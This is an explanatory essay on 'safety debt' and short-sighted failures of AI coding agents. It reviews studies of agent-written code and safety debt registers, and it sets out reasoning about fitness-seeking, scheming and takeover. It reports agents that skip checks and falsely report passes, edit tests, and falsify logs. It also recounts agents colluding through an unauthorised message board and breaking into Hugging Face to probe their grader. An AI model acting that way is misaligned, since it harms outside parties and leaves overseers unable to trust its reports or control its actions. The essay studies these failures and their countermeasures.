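A revert shows that somebody noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change, and chose to undo the change instead of repairing it. Many faults don't lead to a revert. A developer may fix a bug with new code, or leave an old change in place because later work depends on it. A security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and problems with maintainability.

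Reverts are an especially poor measure of omissions because an omission leaves no change to undo. If an agent never tested a backup, the company can restore the earlier code and still not know whether the backup works.

Reverts also don't measure whether people still understand the software. Willison (2026) discusses Margaret-Anne Storey's account of "cognitive debt", in which developers lose track of what a program is meant to do, how it does it, or how to change it. This can happen even if the agent's code is clear and correct. Cognitive debt leaves fewer people able to find a hazard, so in the stock model it lowers the rate at which hazards are removed.

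### More code but few more releases

A hazard in unreleased code can't yet harm a user. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and estimated that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total usage did not.

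Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in later stages of the work, such as review. This suggests that exposure may grow much more slowly than the amount of code. The bottleneck partly acts as a safeguard, because code waits until a person is ready for it. But with 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, the average release contains about twice as many commits as before, which gives its reviewers more to check.

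Companies also have an incentive to remove the bottleneck. The company that He and colleagues studied kept pace by sending work to automated reviewers and, later, to automatic approval. Demirer and colleagues could infer software quality only from measures such as ratings and downloads. They also didn't cover software that companies build for internal use, such as databases that can put records at risk but don't appear in a count of releases.

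### Long-run studies of agent-written code

One direct way to test whether faults build up is to track them after they enter the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 public code repositories. The researchers used tools to scan the code for likely faults before and after each commit, then checked whether the new issues were still present in the latest version. The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026.

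Much of this growth reflects the wider use of AI, but Liu and colleagues also found that old issues were about as likely to survive as recent ones. Of the issues more than nine months old, 22.8% had survived, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If developers had removed a tenth of the remaining issues each week, fewer than 2% would have been left after nine months. This suggests that developers fix most issues quickly and seldom return to the rest. If 22.7% of hazards, the overall survival rate for issues, were never repaired, four new hazards a week would add about 47 lasting ones a year, and the total would keep growing.

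However, 89% of the issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make software harder to maintain but may never cause harm. AI-written commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. In a manual check, about 14% of the reported issues were false alarms, which are more likely to remain in the code because nobody needs to fix them. The study had no comparison group of human-written code, so it provides evidence that issues accumulate, but not that agents cause more accumulation than people do.

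Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, compared agent-written and human-written code in 182 repositories over 13 months. Later commits changed or removed both kinds of code at similar overall rates, but bug fixes changed agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines. Agents' commits also introduced serious security warnings at 1.51 times the human rate for the same amount of source code.

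Each successful fix removes a hazard, so more repair doesn't necessarily mean more debt. Xia and Miller therefore looked at whole repositories month by month. When the agent-written share of the code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was a correction were about 8% higher. The increase was similar for corrections made by people, so it didn't come only from agents fixing their own code. This is the best evidence here that the burden grows with the amount of agent-written code, although other changes over the same period could have increased both.

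Their comparison between projects also supports the emphasis on removal. Agent-written lines needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human-written lines in projects where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher. But the six project characteristics they examined explained only about 6% of the variation between projects, so differences in review are not the whole explanation.

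Other researchers dispute the gap between agents and people. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code and repeated the analysis with different definitions and statistical methods. They used language models to classify the purpose of later changes, then corrected for classification errors. About 24% of changes fixed a defect, both in agent-written code and in human-written code. People made about 88% of the later changes to agent-written code.

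Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and found that the result for corrective maintenance depended on how they classified the changes. This weakens the 49% figure but doesn't refute it. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 commits (κ = 0.94), while the keyword rules Rahman and colleagues tested agreed much less well with their human labels (κ = 0.38).

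Security results are mixed as well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no type of vulnerability that was significantly more common in agents' pull requests overall. Passwords and other credentials written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, although the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared the share of agents' and people's pull requests that introduced bugs in each quarter and found a statistically significant difference in only one.

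The clearest sign that the debt accrues interest comes from *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which covers 807 projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up temporarily, but the code became more complex and triggered more automated warnings. These changes persisted and eventually slowed the projects down, much like the interest in Cunningham's debt metaphor.

The studies give fairly good evidence that minor faults accumulate when AI increases the amount of code, and weaker evidence that each agent-written change is worse than a human one. Faults can accumulate even if agents' changes are no worse, because twice as many changes of the same quality contain twice as many faults. None of these studies counted checks that agents should have run or examined the safety cases of leading AI developers, so they don't directly test Wallich and Douglas's claim that safety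 debt is accumulating rapidly in the most advanced systems.

A study proposed in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) could clarify how agents compare with people. Agents would resolve old software issues, and the researchers would compare the results with the original human fixes to see whether technical debt grows faster across releases in agent-written code. But the plan is to start each agent from the code as it stood just before the human fix. If that doesn't change, the agents won't have to build on their own earlier mistakes, and the study could understate interest, the extra work that existing debt causes later.

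### Debt cards and the register

Wallich and Douglas want developers to keep a safety debt register made up of structured "debt cards". Each card links a safety claim to the evidence for it and the organisation's decisions about it.

Suppose a company launches a chatbot that answers questions about orders, then turns it into an agent that can change customers' accounts. A card for one of its original safety claims might look like this:

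| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The chatbot's mistakes do little harm, because staff make every change to an account |
| Evidence | Staff checked 500 of its written answers before the launch |
| What has changed | It can now issue refunds and edit customer records |
| Gap | Staff no longer make every change, and nobody has tested the agent's actions |
| Decision | Limit refunds to £50, let staff handle record edits until tests are complete, and review the decision in four weeks |

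The evidence on the card is still accurate, but it is no longer adequate because it concerns answers and the agent now takes actions. Without the card, the company might notice that the chatbot passed its safety tests but not ask what they covered.

The register brings the cards together, which, according to Wallich and Douglas, lets organisations add up gaps from the bottom up and assess in advance how their evidence will degrade. For example, five cards might all rely on the same evaluation of one model. If the company replaces the model, the register would show that it has to reconsider all five claims, even if the teams responsible for them rarely talk to each other.

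If a company fills in the evidence in its safety debt register from agents' reports, a false claim that a test was run will make a debt look resolved. Someone should check the test record before closing the entry.

### Whether the debt can be quantified

Critics can object that nobody can calculate a safety debt. If closing a gap requires a scientific discovery, the work required is unknown. Exposure is also uncertain, because it depends on rare failures and future uses of the system. Adding up such guesses could give a company false confidence in a precise total.

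Wallich and Douglas say one advantage of the register is that it handles uncertainty better. A card doesn't need a price to be useful. The company can record that it has no evidence about the agent's actions, limit what the agent may do, and set a review date. It can also rank gaps by their potential harm and by how much relevant evidence it has, without adding them together.

Some running costs are easier to measure. Hydari and colleagues suggest adding up what a company spends on evaluation, monitoring, retries and similar work, and dividing by the number of transactions the agent completes. If the figure rises from 30p to 45p per transaction, the company has reason to investigate. But Hydari and colleagues don't present the figure as a universal metric, and a company could lower it by cutting its monitoring, which would make the debt worse.

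These replies work well for the register, but less well for the claim that safety debt is accumulating rapidly. Measuring the rate of accumulation requires a consistent measure over time. Counting open cards would be a start, though the count could also rise because a company had become more honest about its gaps.

Repaying every debt immediately wouldn't always make sense. Wallich and Douglas object to continually deferring the debt and ask developers to track and manage it, which leaves room for taking on some debt deliberately. The company with the refund agent might reasonably run a two-week trial with 20 customers before paying for a full evaluation. The refund limit keeps the exposure small, and if the trial fails, the company may never need the evaluation.

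This reasoning is sound only if the company counts everyone's losses. A developer who benefits from an early launch while other people bear most of the harm will take on too much safety debt, just as the database agent skips a test whose benefit goes to the user. In the refund trial, the company can address this by telling the 20 customers about the risk and agreeing to cover any losses.

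## Whether short-sighted failures can become catastrophic

The company in the refund trial could promise to cover its customers' losses because those losses would be small and repairable. Nobody could make that promise about a catastrophe, which here means irreversible harm on the scale of a whole society. One example would be people permanently losing control of powerful AI systems.

"Short-sighted" describes a failure's cause, and "catastrophic" describes the size and permanence of its harm, so one failure can be both. Suppose an agent has to test whether a very capable new model is safe to release. The agent aims only to finish the task, so it skips a slow test and reports a pass. The developer then releases the model, which escapes human control. Not every failure is both, however. The loss of the customer records was short-sighted but not catastrophic, and a catastrophe could also come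 from long-term planning, as with a system that behaved well for years while planning to seize power.

| | Typical short-sighted failure | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the system | A near-term result, such as passing a test | Could be long-term power, a near-term result or no harmful aim at all |
| Warning signs | Usually many smaller incidents | Possibly none, if the system hides its behaviour or people patch each incident and carry on |
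| Reversibility | People can usually repair the damage at some cost | People can't recover what they lost |
| Growth of harm | Roughly in proportion to the number of failures | Can accelerate, because early failures weaken the checks that would stop later ones |

Most of the dispute is about how a system with a near-term aim could cause the kind of harm in the right-hand column.

### Why short aims may limit the harm

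The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI systems with short-term aims would be very useful but wouldn't take over the world. They reasoned that extra intelligence brings less and less advantage over longer periods, because chance events make the distant future hard to predict. Over short periods, a capable system can learn quickly from feedback, so they expected companies to get most of the benefit of AI from tasks with short-term, measurable goals.

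They imagined a company whose leaders plan for profit a decade away but give software developers specific targets, such as a faster website. An AI system that takes over the developers' work needs only those targets. If some other system did have long-term aims, it would face people with equally capable short-term systems helping them, and planning further ahead would give it little advantage.

This depends on people getting reliable help from their short-term systems. A company whose agents falsely report that every backup works can't plan well for next year, however good its leaders are at strategy.

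Alex Mallen gives other reasons for reassurance in the Redwood Research essay on fitness-seeking, a model's tendency to aim at whatever gets its behaviour rewarded or selected. He compares fitness-seekers with schemers, which fake good behaviour to gain power for a long-term goal. Fitness-seekers often aim for something people can easily provide, such as a high score. They also tend to be selfish. A model that seeks reward only for its present episode gains nothing when another copy gets away with misbehaviour, and would report that copy if reporting earned a reward.

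Mallen also expects people to notice fitness-seekers sooner. A schemer can wait years for a good opportunity, but a model that wants immediate reward has to cheat right away, and may not care whether anyone finds out later. The main exception is a model that wants developers to keep using it, because it has a reason to hide its own misbehaviour and that of other copies.

A rough calculation shows how much protection a modest aim gives. Let A be the chance that a system gets what it wants by cooperating, B the chance that an attempt to seize control would succeed, and M the value of seizing control divided by the value of what cooperation offers. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the system gains by trying when

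B·M > A

Suppose A is 0.99. A system that would value control of the world a thousand times as much as its ordinary reward (M = 1,000) gains by trying to take control if its chance of success is above about 0.1%. A system that wants only its ordinary reward has M = 1, so it gains only if its chance is above 99%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about these arguments. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some may have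 had no solution. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks.

On 8 July, some of the agents set up an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used it over the next few days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt also described early stopping in Claude models.

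Within hours, the agents could produce the hidden code for any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the grader would also check how they had obtained the code and fail them for cheating. They started several large projects to fool the grader. On 11 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part.

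The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained the code, so they could have passed by submitting it, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Many of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the source. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets.

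OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, after agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The company traced the intrusion to its agents the next day and acknowledged its involvement on 21 July. It then quarantined the main model, delayed some training runs and began tightening its safeguards. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

The incident shows that a near-term aim can lead to severe harm. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the evaluation, and the independent investigators also found that most of the agents were trying to pass the grader. The agents attacked another company without needing a long-term plan. However, the harm was far from catastrophic, and most of it seems to have been repairable.

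The agents misunderstood the grader, which explains part of what happened but not their willingness to break in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during the run. OpenAI says this may have contributed to the model's conduct in July, which supports the view that training rewards shortcuts.

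The incident weakens Mallen's argument from selfishness. The agents had separate tasks and scores, yet some ran experiments to help the others even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it.

Some agents had less to sacrifice, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the hidden code or because they had little budget left. "Recruiters" looked for agents that were running out of budget. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. A selfish aim may therefore give little protection if the model has also learned a habit of helping its peers.

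The evidence on how easily people would notice such failures is mixed. The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But OpenAI took eight days after the break-in to discover what they were doing. Some agents also learned to falsify parts of their own activity logs. They meant to fool the grader, and the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the same methods could have misled a person.

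Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope of their investigation covered mainly 7 to 13 July. They couldn't investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training. Their account and OpenAI's agree on the main points, although OpenAI had seen their findings when it wrote its own report. The incident was an unusually serious case of a known problem. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents in which agents at the major AI companies violated the intentions of developers or users.

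### Sloppy work on safety itself

An agent can contribute to a catastrophe without attacking anything. Developers increasingly rely on AI systems to do research, including research on making later systems safe. In the Redwood Research essay, Mallen argues that fitness-seekers will do this work badly because they try to do well only in ways that someone might check. He calls the result "Potemkin work", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

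The damage could fall mostly on safety because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. A researcher can try a new training method and see whether benchmark scores rise, but may have no comparable test for whether an argument about a future system's motives is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes capabilities research three times as fast and safety research only one and a half times as fast, but both appear to have tripled in speed. After a year, developers would have three years' worth of new capabilities and 18 months' worth of safety research, while believing the two had kept pace.

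In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt adds that this would make it dangerous to hand safety work over entirely to AI systems. Each generation of systems would have to judge whether the next was safe, an open-ended task that people can hardly check. He expects a regime he calls "Slopolis", in which even very capable systems produce poor work that looks good. People might notice the problem and still be unable to solve it.

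The overselling that Greenblatt saw in Claude models and unreliable AI work on safety are both observed parts of this route. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes.

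The agents may have made those mistakes because they lacked judgement, not because they wanted to score well. Mallen accepts that AI systems might lack judgement on any task where training gives little feedback. The investigators also say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI, so its help was useful despite being poor.

The later steps are conjecture. Nobody has shown that sloppy AI research has led a developer to release a dangerous system, or that safety research is falling far behind because of it. Greenblatt thought that in April 2026 the problem probably harmed safety work only modestly more than capabilities work, and expected the gap to widen once companies had fixed the faults that mattered most commercially. Mallen also suggests that sloppy AI research could help by giving people more time, if they intend to slow AI development and do the essential safety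 work themselves.

### How a narrow aim could change or serve someone else

Mallen calls his second mechanism instability. A model may start with a narrow aim and later acquire a broader one, perhaps because someone gives it a very ambitious task or because it has to cover up an earlier lie. It could also discover that nobody is scoring its work any more. A model that had learned to seek reward would then have no obvious aim, and Mallen thinks its reflections on what to do next could lead almost anywhere.

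If the new aim could spread through shared notes or memory, it would need to arise only once. If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of developing an ambitious aim, the chance that at least one of 100,000 independent runs does so is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%.

How far the aim spreads depends on how many other runs each affected run converts. At an average of 0.5, it reaches about two runs in total before dying out, and at 0.9 about ten. If the average stays above 1, it can keep spreading until no agents are left to convert or someone stops it. Mallen thinks long-term aims would have an advantage here, because a system with a long-term aim has a reason to recruit others and one that pursues only its present reward doesn't.

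The early part of this process occurred in the Hugging Face incident. Agents passed methods and sub-goals to each other through the message board, and OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. But the projects they joined were still mostly aimed at passing the evaluation. There is no sign that any agent formed a lasting ambition to gain power, the step that would turn this process into a takeover. Mallen calls instability the most plausible way for AI systems used inside a company to directly cause a catastrophic loss of control, but only "among implausible options".

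The third mechanism is manipulation, which is possible because these systems are easy to satisfy. If a developer can win a model's cooperation with a high score, so can anyone else who can credibly promise one. An ambitious AI system might offer reward to thousands of selfish ones in return for their help, and could easily deliver that reward if it won. Mallen also considers it possible, though quite uncertain, that a model would be influenced by rewards it expected from whoever held power in the future, even if nobody had made it an offer.

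Agents can persuade each other to do things. In one exchange from July, an agent recognised that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then told it to go ahead, giving it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concludes that agents didn't consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. However, the pressure in this exchange came from a peer with a similar task, and the bribery in Mallen's argument remains hypothetical.

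### How later checks could lengthen a model's aims

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied to Barak and Edelman with an example in which every system starts with a short-term aim. A company wants good software from an AI system, so it runs the code and rewards the system according to what users report in the first hour. This also rewards code that hides faults or fakes the reports. Many systems across the economy could hide faults or fake reports at once, each for its own task. People would then find it harder to use one AI system to check another, and would lose the reliable short-term help on which Barak and Edelman's argument depends.

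Christiano thought small cases of such tampering were likely but not very serious. He worried more about a tempting fix, in which the company would look for tampering weeks later, label each case it found as bad behaviour and train against it. The system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn only to avoid tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case, the system would come to care about events weeks away, although the company had wanted only good code.

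The same thing could happen through selection. In Christiano's example, 95% of systems have short-term aims and 5% have long-term ones. If the short-sighted systems tamper carelessly, each round of checks might remove 90% of them, while the systems with long-term aims behave well and survive. Starting from 100 systems, the first round would leave 9.5 with short-term aims and 5 with long-term aims, so about a third of the survivors would have long-term aims. After the second round, 84% would.

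One reader objected that companies would bear the cost of tampering themselves and so would deal with it properly, as they do with dishonest employees. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably affect profits, but replied that a company can often remove a costly symptom with a little more training without finding out whether that training changed the cause. His "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques.

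The July incident supports the first half of Christiano's argument, since hundreds of agents tried to undermine their own evaluation for near-term scores. They worked together more than his example required. The second half is still conjecture, because no published case shows a model developing long-term aims because it was trained against tampering that was discovered late. Christiano thought researchers could probably test whether such training makes models stop tampering or only avoid the kinds that get caught.

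Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay describes a related danger of rewarding models over longer periods. Companies have good reason to train models on real work, which could correct the early stopping and overselling that annoy customers. Real projects are longer than most training tasks, and people may judge them months later. A model that has learned to make an hour's work look successful might then learn to do the same over a month.

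Suppose the company scores the database agent a month after the move, and the backup fails in the third week. The agent can earn its reward by testing the backup at the start, or by altering the records so that the failure looks like someone else's fault. If the company waits a year to score it, an agent that alters the records has to keep up the deception for that year and may need access to more of the company's systems. Greenblatt suggests that such tampering could grow into a takeover as rewards cover longer periods and larger projects, and as models become more capable. MONA would block this escalation because it never reinforces an action for the action's later results.

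Rewarding models over longer periods could also remove the protection that comes from each copy seeking only its own reward. Mallen points out that if developers credit each action according to how much it helps a whole deployment, a model may come to treat the deployment as one long episode. Its copies would then all work towards the same reward.

In outcome enforcement, the last of Mallen's mechanisms, a system takes control because that is the most reliable way to get what it wants. In the inequality, a system with a modest aim (M = 1) tries to seize control once B exceeds A. More capable systems would have a higher B, and A could fall because a system might doubt that people would keep rewarding it while AI was upsetting the balance of power. If A dropped to 0.9, a 91% chance of success would be enough. Mallen has reservations about this route because he thinks systems capable of a takeover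 may no longer be fitness-seekers.

Nobody has observed a model widen its aims in this way during training, let alone seize control to protect a reward. The agreement between Mallen's and Greenblatt's essays also adds little to the strength of the original reasoning, because Mallen wrote most of the passage on takeover in Greenblatt's essay and both build on earlier scenarios by Christiano and Cotra.

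Cotra nevertheless found the July incident far more severe than she had expected. In August 2026 she wrote that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation of their own running inside an AI company, and that this could plausibly grow into a takeover. Her forecast is one expert's judgement and depends on several of the unobserved steps above.

### Whether people can stop the harm in time

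Wallich and Douglas, who proposed the safety debt register, offer a test that doesn't require anyone to know what a system is aiming at. A failure is containable if

time to harm > time to detect + time to respond

A chatbot's mistakes can often be caught before they cause harm. If it gives dangerous advice, someone has to read and act on it, which might take hours. An automatic monitor could flag the answer and block similar ones within minutes.

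An agent with tools can fail the same test even if it runs on the same model. It might delete a server or send out confidential files within minutes, while the company reads its logs only days later. In the database agent's case, if the company wipes the old server ten minutes after the false report, the records are already lost when it reviews the report the following week.

OpenAI's safeguards failed in July. The agents set up the message board on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face about three days later, but OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in. Hugging Face responded much faster and had shut the agents out by 13 July, too late to protect the internal datasets but before any known tampering with public models. The harm was limited only partly because of this response, since many agents had already stopped and the rest had found little that helped them with the grader.

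Reports of a problem have to reach someone who can act on them. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and the evaluations resumed. Agents had a new message board within days.

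The test is also harder to apply when an agent can influence the time to detection. A company might measure a detection time of ten minutes with agents that don't hide anything, but an agent that had learned to falsify its logs could take much longer to detect. An agent can similarly lengthen the response time by copying instructions to other agents, because those instructions remain after it is shut down.

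Delayed harm isn't necessarily easier to contain. Flawed safety research might do no damage for two years, but developers can't use that time to fix a subtle error they haven't noticed. If they discover it only when a system that relied on the research starts to cause harm, nearly all of the two years will have passed, and they will have to respond as fast as the new system acts.

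## What corrects short-sightedness and what the correction costs

If people may not notice a failure in time to stop the harm, they need agents that skip fewer steps. Developers can make skipped steps more visible to the grader, make checks easier to run, count later harm in the reward, or prevent a run from ending until a check has passed. The first three change the agent's incentives, while the last removes the option of skipping the check.

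### What would have saved the customer records

The database agent runs the restore test only if q·s·d·R > c. With the earlier numbers, the test would gain the agent 0.016 and lose it 0.03, so the agent skips it. The table gives the smallest change that would make the test worthwhile.

| Remedy | Change needed |
|---|---|
| The grader catches more unreadable backups | From 10% of them to more than 18.75% |
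| The grader searches logs and fails any run without a restore test | It searches more than 1 run in 70 |
| The restore test becomes cheaper | From 0.03 to less than 0.016 |
| Part of the later loss counts against the reward | More than 0.175% of the loss |
| The harness blocks the end of the run | The harness itself confirms a successful restore |

Checking the log for skipped tests is much more efficient than looking for unreadable backups, because every skipped test leaves a gap in the log but only one in five leaves an unreadable backup. Skipping the test raises the agent's average reward by 0.014, so marking one in every 70 runs that skip it as failed is enough to cancel the advantage.

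The later loss is so large that including a tiny fraction of it in the reward would change the agent's behaviour. To include it, developers can wait for the loss to occur, simulate it (as in hindsight training), or have an overseer anticipate it (as in MONA). Waiting also teaches the agent to work towards more distant results.

If the agent can't finish until it has run the test, it will run the test every time. This works even if the agent tried the test too rarely in training for a better reward to reinforce testing.

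The agent that trusted another server's log is harder to correct. It has concluded that the backup is sound, so making the test easier to run or increasing the penalty for data loss would change little. A log search or a block could still catch the mistake if it checks which server's backup the agent restored.

### Greenblatt's countermeasures

Ryan Greenblatt tried several of these remedies on Claude Opus 4.5. He writes in his Redwood Research essay that he needed fairly extreme measures because the model kept finding reasons to stop.

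One measure was to instruct the model to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored these instructions. An exit checklist, which made the model review whether it had followed its instructions, helped somewhat. The checklist worked better when it also required the model to start a separate copy of itself as a reviewer.

When the reviewer found missing work, however, the model made excuses, such as calling it future work or a documented limitation, and reviewers often accepted them. Reviews could also be much less critical when the working model wrote the reviewer's instructions. Reviewers' ratings were sometimes a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better but achieved less.

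The model didn't follow the checklist properly until Greenblatt added a stop hook, which intercepts attempts to end the run. The hook let the model finish only after it had printed a set statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. This helped, but the model sometimes printed the statement when it was false. A similar hook might remind the database agent of a forgotten restore test, but it wouldn't stop an agent willing to make a false statement.

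The model would fix some of the problems the checklist revealed and skip the remaining steps, so Greenblatt made it restart the checklist each time. He repeatedly told it to fix problems instead of documenting them. He also avoided any hint that it should hurry, and found it best to set budgets higher than he would have liked.

He also added an outer planning agent, which divided the project into smaller tasks, reviewed each worker's work, and created a new task for anything missing. A new worker has an empty context window, so it is less likely to stop for lack of room. Sometimes he had several workers attempt the same task in parallel and a reviewer choose the best result.

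The full setup mostly fixed early stopping, but it slowed the work and bloated the output. Misleading write-ups still fooled the reviewers to some extent.

Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window, which suggests that more context can help even if an agent's underlying tendency changes little. But a very thorough checklist made Opus 4.6 spend too much time on unproductive steps, and he thought this made its performance worse overall. Without one, it still skipped parts of tasks for no good reason. He found no prompt that reliably avoided both problems, so he used a shorter checklist and put separate checks in the software that managed the agents.

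A longer checklist can be worse for the user, because a check is worth running only if q·s·L > c. Many steps on a long checklist look for faults that are unlikely, impossible for the check to find, or unimportant, so they take time but prevent little harm.

Greenblatt didn't run a controlled comparison, and the kind of work he gave the models changed around when Opus 4.6 came out. His account is therefore better evidence of how models get round these defences than of how much each defence helps.

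### Showing the grader what happened

A stop hook that relies on the agent's own statement has the same weakness as a grader that relies on the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that such a grader rewards the report instead of the work. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders rewarding attempts that looked successful.

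Developers can also remove opportunities to cheat, so that the grader doesn't have to detect when agents use them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its defences were in place, coding agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% and read the project's version history, which can reveal the solution, at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%. The defences withhold the tests until grading, reverse any edits to test files, and reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works.

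A grader that wrongly rejects good work can discourage checking too. If it fails sound work with probability e, the expected gain from a check falls from q·s·d·R to

q·s·(d − e)·R

Suppose the database grader catches 25% of unreadable backups. The agent then gains 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 from the test, which is more than the 0.03 it loses by running the test. If the grader also fails 10% of jobs with good backups, the gain falls to 0.024 and the agent skips the test again.

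*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejected correct fixes. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. These scores measure success at coding, so they don't show whether the models learned to check their work more carefully.

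### Credit for partial progress

A pass-or-fail grader gives an agent that finishes most of a job the same reward as one that does nothing. In Li and colleagues' long command-line tasks, such a grader would have counted 491 of 782 runs as complete failures even though they made partial progress.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used partial credit to train a model with 122 billion parameters on 15,000 command-line tasks. Each task had a set of automatic checks, and the reward at the end of a run was

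r = P / 20

where P is the number of checks passed. The typical task had four checks, and the largest had about 35. They rewarded the number of checks instead of the proportion because harder tasks had more checks, so passing half of them represented more work.

Training raised the model's success rate on 89 separate test tasks from 49.4% to 64.0%. In an earlier attempt with pass-or-fail rewards, the rate rose only from 43.8% to 47.2%. That attempt also used different training tasks and a different starting model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of partial credit.

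Partial credit is most useful when complete successes are rare, because training can then reinforce the attempts that got furthest. But it can reduce the incentive to finish a job. Suppose the database move has five checks, one of which looks for a restore test. An agent that skips the test loses its whole reward of 1 under a grader that requires all five checks, but only 0.05 under the formula above. That is still more than the 0.03 it loses by running the test, but a final step that lost it 0.06 would no longer be worthwhile. Developers could correct this by giving more weight to the most important checks.

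Rewarding each additional check can also encourage an agent to continue for too long. In experiments with a smaller 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably. The researchers watched for the same problem in the larger model and didn't see it.

In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to make rewards available earlier by predicting the final result from the first part of a run. Agents trained with these predictions scored 1.9 percentage points higher than agents trained with a method that used complete runs, and their training needed 52.7% fewer tokens. But a score based on the beginning of a run can't show whether the agent carried out a check at the end.

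Developers can reward agents for the results of self-checking. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards intermediate pieces of work that pass an outside check, even if the agent made an error earlier. The method counts a run as self-consistent only if every applicable check passes. The paper suggests that this encourages agents to check and revise their work as they go, though its argument is largely intuitive. One advantage over rewarding reflection directly is that agents gain nothing from long self-criticism that leaves their errors in place.

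### Training agents to admit omissions

Another approach is to get agents to disclose what they have skipped. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept that trains models to follow their main answer with a second output, the confession, which reports when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026, quoted in Willison, 2026) explain that training rewards the confession solely for honesty. They compare it to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained from the bad behaviour. Since a model has little to lose by confessing, they hypothesise that it will learn to confess as honestly as it can.

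Confession training wouldn't change the database agent's incentive to skip the test, because the reward for the main job stays the same. But the company would learn from an honest confession, three weeks before the disk failed, that the backup was untested. It could then run the test itself or enter the gap in its debt register. The confession helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. Confession training also wouldn't help with the agent that relied on the wrong log, because that agent hasn't detected its mistake.

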